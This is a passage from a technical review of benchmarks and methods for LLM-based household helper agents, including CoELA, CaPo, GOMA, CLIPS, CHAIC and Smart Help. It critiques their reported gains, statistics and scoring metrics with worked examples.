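The paper's introduction reports that CoELA improves efficiency by more than 40%, but that figure compares two agents with one, and adding a second planner already produces most of the improvement. In C-WAH, two CoELA agents needed 18 fewer steps than the 75 taken by two planners with symbolic observations, and 11 fewer than the 103 taken with images.

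These are modest gains from a small sample. The planner scores are averages over five runs, but the CoELA scores come from a single run because GPT-4 was expensive. A run of C-WAH is ten episodes, so one bad search could shift the average by several steps.

Replacing one planner with CoELA produced most of the benefit. Replacing the second saved only two more steps in C-WAH and added only two to four points in TDW-MAT. The planner in the mixed team doesn't use CoELA's messages, so the larger gain probably came from CoELA's choice of actions.

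The choice of language model mattered a lot. LLaMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did worse than two planners in both versions of TDW-MAT. Zhang and colleagues then trained it further on 572 examples of good behaviour, which people picked from 2,000 produced by GPT-4 agents. After this training, it nearly caught up with GPT-4, and it did better than GPT-4 on the non-food tasks when the agents relied on their own vision (66% against 61%). With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the agents took more steps in C-WAH, made more reasoning errors about the state of the home and sent more useless messages.

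A team trained by reinforcement learning delivered only 15% of the objects, even with a full map and exact labels. It trained for only 200,000 frames, about 67 episodes, so this result is no real evidence against learned teamwork.

### Whether the messages helped

Zhang and colleagues switched off communication between two CoELA agents and saw no significant drop in performance. They attribute this to the time it takes to send a message and to the difficulty of modelling the partner well enough to know what is worth saying.

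The design of C-WAH probably contributes as well. One planner can finish the average task alone in 111 steps, well inside the limit, and an agent can tell from a plate on the table that it has already been put there. Two agents that share a goal list and can see reasonably well can therefore do fairly well without messages. Messages would matter more in a test that gave the agents different abilities or kept them apart. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) takes the first approach. It adds a message channel to PARTNR, a set of household tasks for two agents in the Habitat simulator, and pairs a four-legged robot with a humanoid. Only the humanoid can change an object's state, so the four-legged robot has to find objects and bring them within reach, and neither can finish alone.

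Messages made a clearer difference when the partner was a person. Eight participants played Alice in 80 trials on the ten C-WAH test tasks. They worked alone, with a planner that sent template messages, with CoELA, and with a CoELA that couldn't talk. They finished in fewer steps with CoELA than with the planner, and were slower when CoELA couldn't talk. They rated their trust in CoELA at 6.3 out of 7 when it could talk and 4.7 when it couldn't (p = .0003).

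The trust result is large and plausible, though each condition had only about 20 trials, several from the same person. If the statistical test treated those trials as independent, the p-value overstates the certainty. The rating question also asked participants whether they would rather do the task alone, so it measures preference as well as trust.

The two findings are compatible if messages help language models and people in different ways. A language model gains little from a message about its partner's progress if that progress is already in its memory. A person wants to know what the agent is doing, and one sentence is enough to tell them.

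Some of CoELA's messages were unhelpful. In one TDW-MAT episode, Alice saw Bob holding a container in one hand and a burger in the other, and told him to put the burger into the container, which he was already doing. CoELA reasons only about whole plans such as "fetch the burger", so it couldn't tell that an action was in progress.

### CaPo: agreeing on a plan first

CoELA chooses one move at a time, whereas the agents in *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) agree on a longer plan before moving. One agent, picked at random, drafts a plan that assigns subtasks to both. The other criticises the plan based on what it has seen, and the first revises it, for up to three rounds. The agents reopen the discussion whenever one finds a target object or completes a subtask.

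In the CaPo paper's example, CoELA agents carry objects to the bed one at a time and ignore a basket. The CaPo agents agree that Alice will fill the basket while Bob carries the rest and searches.

Liu and colleagues report these results for TDW-MAT with exact labels:

| Language model | CoELA | CaPo | Where CoELA's score came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 84% | Liu and colleagues ran it |
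| GPT-4 | 85% | 89% | The original CoELA paper |

On C-WAH with GPT-4, CaPo finished in 51 steps with symbolic input and 83 with image input, compared with 57 and 92 for CoELA. The CoELA figures again come from the older paper.

Only the first row of the table is a like-for-like comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4 in 2023 and Liu and colleagues ran it later, so a change in the model could explain part of the four-point gap. That gap is also about ten of the 240 objects in the test set. The 12-point gap with GPT-3.5 is more convincing, and CaPo scored 84%, 82% and 84% in three runs with that model.

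Liu and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using GPT-3.5. Agents with no shared plan delivered 73% of the objects. Having one agent draft a plan raised this to 74%, discussing the draft raised it to 77%, and updating the plan during the task raised it to 84%. The later updates therefore helped more than the initial discussion, which makes sense because neither agent knows at the start where anything is.

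Communication takes up a larger share of an episode in real time than in frames. In a typical food episode, the agents revised the plan 14 times, and their messages used 56 of the 3,000 frames, under 2%. Each revision took about 20 seconds of real time, so the revisions together took nearly five of the episode's 26 minutes. The benchmark counts the length of a message but not the time spent composing it, which makes agents that deliberate at length look more efficient than they are.

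CaPo lost nearly all of its advantage over CoELA when its partner was a planner that couldn't discuss anything, scoring 82% in TDW-MAT against CoELA's 81%. Liu and colleagues also had three people play Bob in C-WAH. They needed 44 steps on average with CaPo and 47 with CoELA, and they trusted CaPo slightly more than CoELA (6.3 against 6.0). Three people are too few to support either difference.

### REVECA: checking whether the partner got there first

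*REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness: an agent's memories can become outdated. For example, Alice may plan to fetch a wine glass she saw in the bedroom 30 steps ago, but Bob may have taken it since.

REVECA has a language model reconstruct where Bob probably went in those 30 steps. If he is unlikely to have touched the glass, Alice goes ahead. Otherwise she asks him, which takes one step and can save her a wasted trip across the home. If he says he took it, she drops the plan.

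The system also deals with clutter by having the language model rate each object's relevance to the goal as strong, medium, low or none when an agent first sees it. The planner considers only the highest-rated objects, and among equally relevant ones it prefers those nearer to the agent than to its partner. Seo and colleagues found that the model planned much better when given phrases such as "I'm closer than Bob" than when given distances in numbers. To test the relevance ratings, they made Noisy-C-WAH, a version of C-WAH with extra objects unrelated to the goal.

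Seo and colleagues report that REVECA outperformed CoELA and the planners in success, efficiency and robustness. REVECA ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, while the comparison includes scores for CoELA on GPT-4, so that comparison changes both the model and the method. Their tests on both C-WAH versions with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 are better evidence of whether the method works across models. They also measured how far each agent walked, which is useful because two agents can finish in the same number of steps even if one of them wanders.

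### CoBel-World, and a rerun of the earlier systems

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoBel-World, a system that stores each agent's beliefs about the home, such as "Alice believes Bob is holding a banana", and about its partner's beliefs, such as "Alice believes that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom". A language model updates these beliefs after each observation or message and predicts what the partner will do next. An agent sends a message only when it detects a problem, such as both agents planning to search the same room, or only one of them knowing where the apple is.

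Wang and colleagues also reran CoELA and CaPo on the same three language models, three times each. This is the best-controlled comparison of the systems on TDW-MAT.

| Team of two | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | 77.2% | 62.9% | 80.7% |
| CaPo | 64.6% | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| CoBel-World | 84.6% | 79.7% | 85.1% |

Two rule-based planners, which use no language model, scored 75.8%.

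CaPo scored below CoELA with every model, the opposite of the result in its own paper. The gap with GPT-4o is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap with Qwen3-32B is about 13 points, several times the variation between runs. The prompts may suit some models better than others, and Liu and colleagues wrote theirs for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and Wang and colleagues may have done the same.

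The planners scored higher than CoELA and CaPo with DeepSeek-V3.2, and higher than CaPo with Qwen3-32B. Both models are far newer than the GPT-4 of 2023, so a newer model doesn't automatically make a better partner in this benchmark. The planners scored exactly the same in all three trials, even though the original version explores at random, so Wang and colleagues probably repeated one random seed. The planners' true average could be a few points higher or lower.

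According to Wang and colleagues, CoBel-World cut communication by 64–79% and improved efficiency by 4–28% compared with the strongest alternative. In TDW-MAT, messages take so few frames that sending fewer of them saves little time. The gain in delivered objects there must therefore come mostly from better plans, with less duplicated work between the agents.

### Limits of the test sets

*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which presents a method for planning around uncertainty, still used the same ten C-WAH episodes, along with TDW-MAT. Researchers have now compared systems on these ten tasks for three years, and designers who adjust their prompts after looking at failures there are in effect training on the test set.

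C-WAH has no separate training tasks either. *LLawCo* (2026) left it out for this reason, since its method trains the models further before testing them. It used TDW-MAT, which has training scenes, and its own extension of PARTNR, which adds dialogue.

A team that wants to use C-WAH can get around both problems with some work. The goals are lists of predicates, so a program can generate more, and VirtualHome has other apartments where the tasks could be set. The new scores would not be comparable with the published ones, so the team would also need to rerun CoELA and the planner pair on the new tasks, with a silent version of each agent to measure what the messages contribute.

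### GOMA: speaking when it would change the plan

GOMA returns to the assistance problem. The helper doesn't know the goal at the start, both agents see only part of the home, and the helper has to decide at each step whether to say something.

Ying and colleagues observe that a person and a helper will plan well together if they believe the same things. Making all their beliefs match would take a lot of talk, most of it useless. The person setting the table doesn't need to hear about a book in the bedroom. GOMA therefore selects the one fact that, if shared, would most change what one of them is about to do.

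For each fact $s_n$ that the helper knows, such as the location of a plate, it computes the value of sharing it:

$$R(\text{share } s_n) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_H(a \mid b_H^{+s_n}, g)\,\big\|\,\pi_H(a \mid b_H, g)\big) - C.$$

Here $\pi_H(a \mid b_H, g)$ is the helper's prediction of the person's next action, given the person's belief $b_H$ and goal $g$, and $b_H^{+s_n}$ is the same belief after the person learns $s_n$. The KL divergence measures how far this prediction shifts when the person learns $s_n$, and is zero when it does not change. $C$ is the cost of speaking. The helper averages its predictions over the goals and beliefs the person might have.

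Suppose the person wants a plate and is walking towards the fridge, but the helper knows the plates are on the coffee table. The helper predicts a 90% chance that the person will continue to the fridge and a 10% chance that they will turn to the coffee table. If it told them where the plates are, it would expect 5% and 95% instead. The divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2.0. Subtracting a speaking cost of 0.5 gives a value of 1.5, so the helper speaks. If the person were already walking to the coffee table, the message wouldn't change the prediction. Speaking would then have a value of −0.5, which is less than the 0 for silence, so the helper would keep quiet.

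The value of a question works the same way, except that it measures how much the answer would change the helper's own plan. The helper picks the best option, and GPT-4 puts it into words.

The formula measures how much the plan changes but not how many steps the change saves, a weakness that Ying and colleagues accept in exchange for speed. If the plates were in the cupboard next to the fridge, the divergence could still be 2.0 even though the change saved only two steps. A builder could multiply the score by the expected saving, but this would require more planning. The planner also has to give every action a nonzero probability, because the divergence is infinite if the person's old plan ruled out the new action.

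A GOMA helper can ask only about the state of the home, such as where the wine glass is, and not about the person's goal, such as which table they want to set. It has to infer the goal from the person's actions and requests, using a list of possible goals that it receives in advance. The formula would also allow questions about the goal. A helper could treat "the plates belong on the coffee table" as another fact to ask about, and ask when the answer would change its own plan the most.

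### How GOMA performed

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in 25 simulated VirtualHome scenarios, three times each. The scripted planner described earlier played the person, so the helper heard only part of the goal and had to infer the rest. They compared GOMA with the person working alone, a silent helper, a helper that shared random facts, and CoELA.

GOMA finished in 20.1 steps on average, a speedup of 0.56, and did better than every alternative (p < .01). Ying and colleagues give the other methods' speedups only in a chart, but the number and content of the messages explain much of the difference. CoELA sent about three messages per episode, nearly all about its own part of the task. When the person asked it to find a fork, it later reported where it had found one but never mentioned the objects the person was still looking for. The random sharer sent more than five messages per episode,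 mostly irrelevant, and did slightly better than sending no messages because one was occasionally useful.

The comparison is a little unfair to CoELA. Zhang and colleagues designed it for two equals with the same list, where it is reasonable for each agent to report its own progress. Ying and colleagues used it as a helper with an inferred goal. The two systems also choose their actions differently, so the silent helper is the better baseline for judging the messages themselves.

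The speedup also doesn't penalize messages. A GOMA helper can act and speak in the same step, whereas a C-WAH agent has to stop working to send a message. Ying and colleagues report a second measure, total cost, that counts messages as well as steps, and GOMA had the lowest total cost too. In their companion test in the cooking game Overcooked, GOMA's total cost was 58.1, compared with 65.1 for a silent helper and 72.0 for a helper that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked for news.

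Twelve people then did five trials each, one in every condition. GOMA again had the greatest speedup and the best ratings on all four questions, which covered helpfulness, understanding of the goal, useful communication and excessive talk. Because people ignored the random sharer's messages, it lost its small advantage over sending none.

The human test had 60 trials, three for each of 20 scenarios. If each scenario was a different chore, no chore was done under all five conditions, and some of the differences between helpers could be due to the chores. The paper's large simulated test is more reliable for ranking the helpers, and the human test is more useful for learning what people thought of them.

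CoELA and GOMA inferred the goal by the same method, yet participants thought that only GOMA understood what they wanted, because it mentioned things relevant to them while CoELA talked about itself. A survey rating of "this assistant understands my goal" therefore measures what the helper says about the goal. Testers can learn what the helper inferred by reading its goal probabilities directly.

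### CLIPS: reading an ambiguous request

People often say less than they mean and rely on context for the rest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a helper designed for such requests. In one of the paper's VirtualHome problems, a person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't say how many, but the plates make it clear that the person wants three of each.

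CLIPS extends inverse planning to words. It assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind for both agents, acts on their own part of it, and occasionally mentions a few important steps from the rest. It then asks which goal would best explain both the actions and the words:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \propto P(g)\;P(\text{actions} \mid g)\;P(\text{words} \mid g).$$

To compute the last term, CLIPS lists the requests that would fit each plan, and a language model estimates how likely a speaker would be to phrase each one in the observed words.

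Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the person has put three plates on the table and asked for forks and knives.

| Goal | Actions | Words | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for three with forks and knives | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 92% |
| Table for three with forks and spoons | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 5% |
| Forks and knives in the dishwasher | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 3% |

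Based on the actions alone, the first two goals would be tied at 49% each, and based on the words alone, the first and third would be tied at 49% each. Combining the actions and words makes the first goal the most likely.

The helper must not use its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. If it has stood still so far and treats that as part of the joint plan, it may infer that the person's goal needs no help and keep standing still. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on what the person does and says. Any helper that feeds the full history of both agents into a goal-inference model, including a language model, can make the same mistake.

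Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 VirtualHome problems. Precision and recall measure how well the helper chose what to do, and plan length is given relative to that of CLIPS.

| Helper | Probability of the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
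| Literal reading of the request | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

The problems used to test CLIPS were written to spread the information across actions and words in different ways, which favours a method that combines the two. Each problem had only 6 to 12 possible goals, compared with 661 in Online Watch-And-Help, and CLIPS scored every one. For a longer list, it would need to sample goals, as NOPA does. The helper also stopped updating its estimate of the goal once the person had finished speaking, so these problems don't test whether it would notice a mistake later.

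In a separate puzzle with locked doors and coloured gems, 100 people judged the same situations as CLIPS, and CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.93. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.10, but it was a 2023 model given a single attempt per problem, so this is weak evidence about what current models can do.

CLIPS interprets messages but does not ask questions. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it considers possible, and this calculation does not account for actions whose only benefit is information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name clarifying questions as the next step. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) also treats language as probabilistic evidence in an explicit calculation, and applies it to jobs that arrive while the agents are working, when a request like "can you get that one too?" depends on what came before.

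## Helping a partner with physical limits

In Watch-And-Help and its direct successors, either agent can do almost every step of the chore. The helper can save time by taking over almost any part of the work, as long as the two agents don't duplicate each other's efforts. If the main agent can't do some of the steps, the helper has to do them, and time it spends on steps the main agent could do itself may be wasted.

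### A partner who can't reach the high shelf

Suppose six bowls have to go on the dinner table. Four are on a low counter and take 100 frames each to fetch. The other two are on a high shelf and take 200 frames each. Each agent carries one bowl at a time.

If both agents can reach the shelf, a helper that always takes the nearest bowl does well. Each agent fetches two low bowls and then a high one, and they finish after 400 frames. They also finish after 400 frames if the helper goes to the shelf first while the main agent clears the counter.

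If the main agent is a child who can't reach the shelf, the nearest-bowl helper still takes two low bowls while the child takes the other two. The helper then has to fetch both high bowls while the child waits, so the job takes 600 frames. With the shelf-first helper, the job still takes only 400 frames.

To go to the shelf first, the helper has to know that the child wants the high bowls and can't reach them. If she never goes near the shelf, she may not want the bowls, or she may be unable to reach them. A failed attempt to grab a bowl is much more informative, since it shows that she wants it and suggests that she can't reach it.

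### The limits that CHAIC simulates

Du and colleagues gave CHAIC four kinds of limited partner and eight tasks, one of them with an unlimited partner for comparison.

| Partner | Limit | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Reaches up to 1.5 m | Objects, containers or the destination are high up; fragile objects may break |
| Wheelchair user | Reaches from 0.25 to 1.5 m; furniture can block the way | Objects on the floor; obstacles between rooms |
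| Person walking a bicycle | Moves slowly and has to park the bicycle before picking anything up | Shopping with a child who may run off |
| Frail person | Has one-sixth of the normal strength | Loading furniture onto a truck, where two agents can lift together |

An action beyond the partner's limit can still succeed, with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-\delta/\alpha}}{\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is how far the action exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.3 m and $\beta$ were 2, a child reaching for a bowl 0.3 m too high would succeed 18% of the time. If an action exceeds several limits, the simulator multiplies the probabilities.

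The helper therefore has to treat each attempt as evidence, not proof, of its partner's limits. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that its partner has a short reach. At the high shelf, a partner with a short reach fails 80% of grabs, and one with normal reach fails 5%. One failed grab raises the probability of a short reach to 80%, and a second raises it above 98%.

The helper receives colour and depth images from its own viewpoint, along with its own position and what it is holding. An earlier version of the benchmark also gave it the partner's whole action history, but Du and colleagues removed this after reviewers objected that it was unnatural. The helper must now keep the partner in view to learn what the partner is doing, which leaves less time for carrying. It must also infer the goal, which usually involves about ten objects, mostly of one kind such as fruit, plus one object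 of another kind.

The partner follows written rules and goes for the nearest target it knows about. As Du and colleagues describe them, these rules ignore the partner's own reach, so a child will try for a bowl she can't reach. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years knows which shelves are too high and may not try at all, and the helper would then not see a failed attempt, which is its best evidence.

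### What the CHAIC helpers achieved

Du and colleagues tested a rule-based helper that picks the nearest object and two helpers that use language models. One uses GPT-4o, which received the last ten images. The other uses GPT-4, which received text, including the output of a network they had trained on 3,000 video clips to recognise the partner's actions. The network distinguishes successful from failed attempts to pick something up or put it down, and was right on 86% of validation clips. An oracle helper follows the same rules as the rule-based one, but has access to the goal and the true identity of every object it sees.

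The table gives the transport rate.

| Task | Partner alone | Random | Rules | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 53% | 52% | 64% | 63% | 65% | 77% |
| High objects | 30% | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| High containers | 37% | 36% | 45% | 43% | 49% | 69% |
| High destination | 28% | 33% | 35% | 26% | 36% | 61% |
| Objects on the floor | 51% | 50% | 66% | 69% | 70% | 82% |
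| Obstacles | 7% | 21% | 44% | 40% | 42% | 60% |
| Shopping | 37% | 39% | 49% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Moving house | 17% | 48% | 65% | 70% | 69% | 76% |

GPT-4 scored highest among the non-oracle helpers on six tasks, but each task has only 12 test episodes and the standard errors are two to five points. Its lead over the fixed rules is convincing only in the shopping task.

The tasks also differ in how much the physical limit matters. When the objects were on the floor, the wheelchair user delivered 51% of them alone, almost the same as the 53% for a partner without physical limits, so that task hardly tests adaptation. In the obstacle and moving tasks, the partner was nearly stuck without help, and even a random helper roughly tripled the transport rate. In the moving task, every piece of furniture is a target, so the helper has no goal to infer.

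The language models didn't always respond to their partner's physical limits, even when the partner was stuck. With obstacles between the rooms, they often carried objects themselves when they could have cleared a path for the wheelchair. GPT-4o tended to follow its partner around and sometimes blocked the way, which may be why having it as a helper was worse than having no helper when the destination was high up. These models date from mid-2024, so current ones may do better.

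Du and colleagues describe the oracle as close to the best possible helper, but it is the nearest-bowl helper from the example with perfect knowledge of the goal. A helper that chose objects by what its partner couldn't reach might beat it. Whether the transport rate would reward this depends on the time limit, as the number of bowls delivered shows:

| Frames elapsed | Nearest bowl first | High shelf first |
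|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 3 |
| 300 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 5 | 6 |
| 600 | 6 | 6 |

The helper that ignores its partner's reach scores higher with a limit of 200 frames. CHAIC teams usually run out of time too, since even the oracle's team never averaged more than 82%.

None of CHAIC's metrics measures whether the helper inferred its partner's physical limit. Its "goal inference accuracy" is the share of the helper's deliveries that the partner wanted. This ranged from 25% to 74% for GPT-4 and from 82% to 91% for the oracle. In the shopping task, the model's prompt even states that its partner is walking a bicycle and "moves slow". To test whether the helper can infer the limit, a builder could ask it at intervals to state its partner's reach and strength, then compare the answers with the true values.

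### Smart Help: finding the step that holds the partner back

CHAIC also reports the helper's share of the work and treats a larger share as better. Smart Help, by contrast, penalises help that the partner didn't need.

The simulated partner has six abilities, each a number from 0 to 1: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. It has either full ability or one limitation. Its task is to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy a room, and each task is a series of goals. For coffee, the partner has to get a mug, put it in the machine, switch the machine on and switch it off. If it can't operate the switch, it will get stuck at the third goal, and the helper should do only that step.

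The helper receives a symbolic description of what it can see, including its partner's last action and whether it succeeded. A network uses the last five observations to estimate the current goal and the six abilities together. Cao and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 short sequences and report 83.6% accuracy for goals, but give no separate figure for abilities.

A second network chooses the helper's actions. During training, it earns 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but loses 30 if the partner could have done it alone, a net loss of 10 points for unnecessary help. If $q$ is the probability that the partner could complete the goal alone, the expected reward for helping is $20 - 30q$ points before step penalties, so the helper should help unless $q$ is above two-thirds. If each bowl in the shelf example counted as a goal, the nearest-bowl helper would earn 20 points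 for its four bowls, and the shelf-first helper would earn 40 for its two.

This penalty works only if the helper has already learned to help. When Cao and colleagues applied it from the start of training, the helper succeeded in 18% of episodes, compared with 42% without it. They therefore trained the final version for 840 rounds without the penalty, then for another 240 with it.

| Helper | Success rate | Helping Necessity | Helping Rate | Average steps |
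|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.345 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 22.9 |
| Tree search and rules, inferred goal | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.400 | 24.7 |
| Watch-And-Help style, true goal | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.678 | 16.3 |
| Watch-And-Help style, random goal | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 29.0 |
| Smart Help model, penalty never applied | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.496 | 24.4 |
| Smart Help model, full version | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.506 | 24.7 |

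Helping Rate measures how often the partner got help when they needed it. Both Watch-And-Help-style helpers use the planner from the third row, and neither accounts for what the partner can do.

The full model did much better than the planner given an inferred goal, but the planner given the true goal beat it on every measure. Knowing the goal seems to matter more in this benchmark than knowing the partner's abilities. One reason may be that a partner who can't do a step stays stuck on it. A helper that always works on its partner's current goal will then often do that step without estimating any ability.

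### Whether Smart Help's scores catch a helper that does too much

Helping Necessity is meant to measure restraint. For each successful episode, it is the share of the helper's completed goals that the partner couldn't have done alone. Failed episodes count as zero, and the score is averaged over all episodes.

Combining restraint and success in one score makes the result hard to interpret. A helper that finishes every task but does half of its work unnecessarily scores 0.5, as does a helper that finishes half the tasks and does no unnecessary work. A person might feel very differently about the two, so a tester should report the share of necessary help separately from the success rate.

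The published numbers don't fit this definition either. Under it, Helping Necessity can't exceed the success rate, but it does in four of the seven rows above, including the full model's. Cao and colleagues must have computed something slightly different, and anyone reusing the score should check their code. They also call the true-goal planner's necessity score relatively low and attribute this to its tendency to take over, but at 0.610 the score is the highest in their table.

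The tests also leave out the cases where a helper should most clearly hold back. Of the 21 combinations of three tasks and seven types of partner, Cao and colleagues excluded the seven in which the partner could finish alone, so a helper would never lose points for interfering when it isn't needed.

The penalty raised Helping Necessity only slightly, from 0.455 to 0.498, and barely changed success. If each of the 14 remaining combinations ran three times in all ten test rooms, there were 420 episodes, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

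Du and colleagues also ran the Smart Help method in CHAIC, where it did worse than having no helper in five of the eight tasks. Its network identified the partner's goal 93% of the time, so goal inference was probably not the problem. Du and colleagues trained the action network for only 10,000 steps per task, because simulating that many steps in ThreeDWorld took a day. This short training makes the result weak evidence against the method.

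### Learning a partner's abilities across several chores

Both benchmarks start afresh with each episode, but a person's reach doesn't change from day to day. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026), the helper carries what it learns from one chore to the next. It knows the goal and has to infer a list of what its partner can and can't do.

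After each chore, the method draws 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities. For each list, it plans how the two agents would have done the chore, and it keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household, with 20 abilities to estimate, its estimates were almost entirely correct after five chores.

In Overcooked, the method learned to avoid assigning jobs that were impossible for the partner, but it still often failed to predict what the partner would do. There are many good ways to make a salad, and knowing the partner's limits doesn't reveal which one they will choose.

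Tisnikar and colleagues then collected 225 games from 15 people, with some actions disabled in the interface. Comparing each list with a single plan worked badly because people rarely followed that plan. Comparing it with up to 50 different plans reduced the share of abilities inferred wrongly from 49%, 75% and 46% for the three types of limit to 29%, 39% and 27%. But by their descriptions, the first and third types lack three of the ten abilities. For those types, the improved method was barely better than assuming that the partner could do everything, which would have been wrong on 30% of abilities.

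*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) compares its work with both benchmarks, but it infers a robot partner's joint and speed limits. *Moving Out* (2025) studies two agents carrying awkward objects together, using demonstrations from 36 people. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) scores help by how many steps it saves a person without interrupting them, which is another way to discourage intrusive help.

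### How the simulated limits compare with disabled people's accounts

The CHAIC and Smart Help papers do not report that disabled people chose or checked the simulated limits. CHAIC draws on earlier research into accessible design but gives no source for its reach ranges, and its documentation says the dataset includes only simulated human figures. Smart Help had no human participants, so its penalty for unwanted help represents an emotional reaction that the study did not measure. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026) argues that research on people working with AI agents has largely overlooked disabled people, and says its framework still needs testing with them.

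Studies of assistive technology for older people suggest that the benchmarks miss people's preferences about when and how they are helped. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full and during routines such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred to ask for it. Smart Help's definition would class help as unnecessary for someone who could manage but has their hands full. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents and the other groups interviewed all put residents' autonomy ahead of care, so a resident could refuse help that a robot judged necessary.

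*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) applies a principle from occupational therapy to a robot that helps people with dementia take their medication. The robot should give the least help necessary at each step and adjust as the person's abilities fluctuate. Smart Help's penalty is a crude version of this principle, since its helper either does a step or leaves it to a partner whose abilities stay fixed throughout an episode.

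A benchmark builder could check the simulated limits fairly easily by showing replays to people with similar limits. Wheelchair users could say whether they would keep trying for an object they can't reach, and what they would want a helper to do at that point.

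## Measuring help, and detecting when it hurts

Papers on household helpers report success rates, speedups, transport rates and efficiency improvements, and the same result can look about twice as good on one scale as on another. In C-WAH, one planner alone needed 111 steps on average and two CoELA agents needed 57. Zhang and colleagues' CoELA paper reports this as a 49% improvement, but calculated as a speedup it is 95%.

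### What each score measures

*Success rate* is the share of episodes in which every goal predicate is true before the time limit. It gives no credit for a nearly finished job, so a team that always leaves one fork off the table scores zero. *PARTNR* (2024), a set of two-agent household tasks in the Habitat simulator, therefore also reports *percent complete*, the share of a task's conditions that the agents meet.

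*Speedup* compares the length of an episode with and without the helper:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{help}}} - 1.$$

If the main agent takes 100 steps alone and 80 with the helper, the speedup is 25%, but the helper saves only 20% of the steps. A speedup of $S$ means the helper saves a share $S/(1+S)$ of the steps, so a speedup of 19.7% means it saves 0.197/1.197 = 16.5% of them. Speedup is also asymmetric, because a helper that halves the number of steps scores +100% and one that doubles it scores −50%.

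*Cumulative reward*, which Puig and colleagues use in Watch-And-Help, combines success and speed. Each step costs 0.004 and reaching the goal earns 1:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathbb{1}(s^t = s_g) - 0.004\big].$$

Success at step 100 gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Success at step 250, the last one allowed, gives 0, and failure gives −1. Over many episodes, the average reward is

$$\bar{R} = p - 0.004\,\bar{L},$$

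where $p$ is the success rate and $\bar{L}$ is the average length, with failed episodes counted as 250 steps. One percentage point of success is therefore worth 2.5 steps.

At this exchange rate, a speedup can offset many failures. On the mixed-activity test set of Watch-And-Help, the planner helper had a speedup of 0.21, but the success rate fell from 95.4% to 88.6%. That 6.8-point drop is worth 17 steps, about what a speedup of 0.21 would save if the main agent alone averaged 100 steps. The reward would then hardly change, although the number of failures more than doubled.

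Cumulative reward also depends on the number of steps saved, whereas speedup depends on the proportion. Saving 20 steps adds 0.08 to the reward whether the task takes 40 steps or 200, but the speedup is 100% for the short task and 11% for the long one.

*Transport rate* is the share of target objects delivered before time runs out. TDW-MAT has ten objects per episode, so each is worth ten percentage points. The score ignores delivery times, so a team that delivers all ten objects in half the time gets no extra credit. A gain in transport rate converts to an equal speedup only if deliveries come at a steady pace. With exact object labels, one planner delivered 50% of the objects and two planners delivered 75%, which would be a 50% speedup at a steady pace. Real deliveries are uneven because agents can bring several objects in one container and the hardest objects to find tend to come last.

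*Efficiency improvement* is the difference between two results divided by the larger one. Going from 111 steps to 57 gives 54/111 = 49%. For transport rates, going from 0.50 to 0.85 gives 0.35/0.85 = 41%, although the pair delivered 70% more objects than the single agent. For step counts, the score equals the share of steps saved if the helper speeds things up, and the speedup if the helper slows them down. Halving the time scores +50% and doubling it scores −50%, whereas the speedups would be +100% and −50%.

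The table converts between the scores for a main agent that takes 100 steps alone and always succeeds.

| Steps with the helper | Speedup | Change in steps | Efficiency improvement | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +100% | −50% | +50% | 0.80 |
| 80 | +25% | −20% | +20% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 125 | −20% | +25% | −20% | 0.50 |
| 200 | −50% | +100% | −50% | 0.20 |

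### Failed episodes and misleading averages

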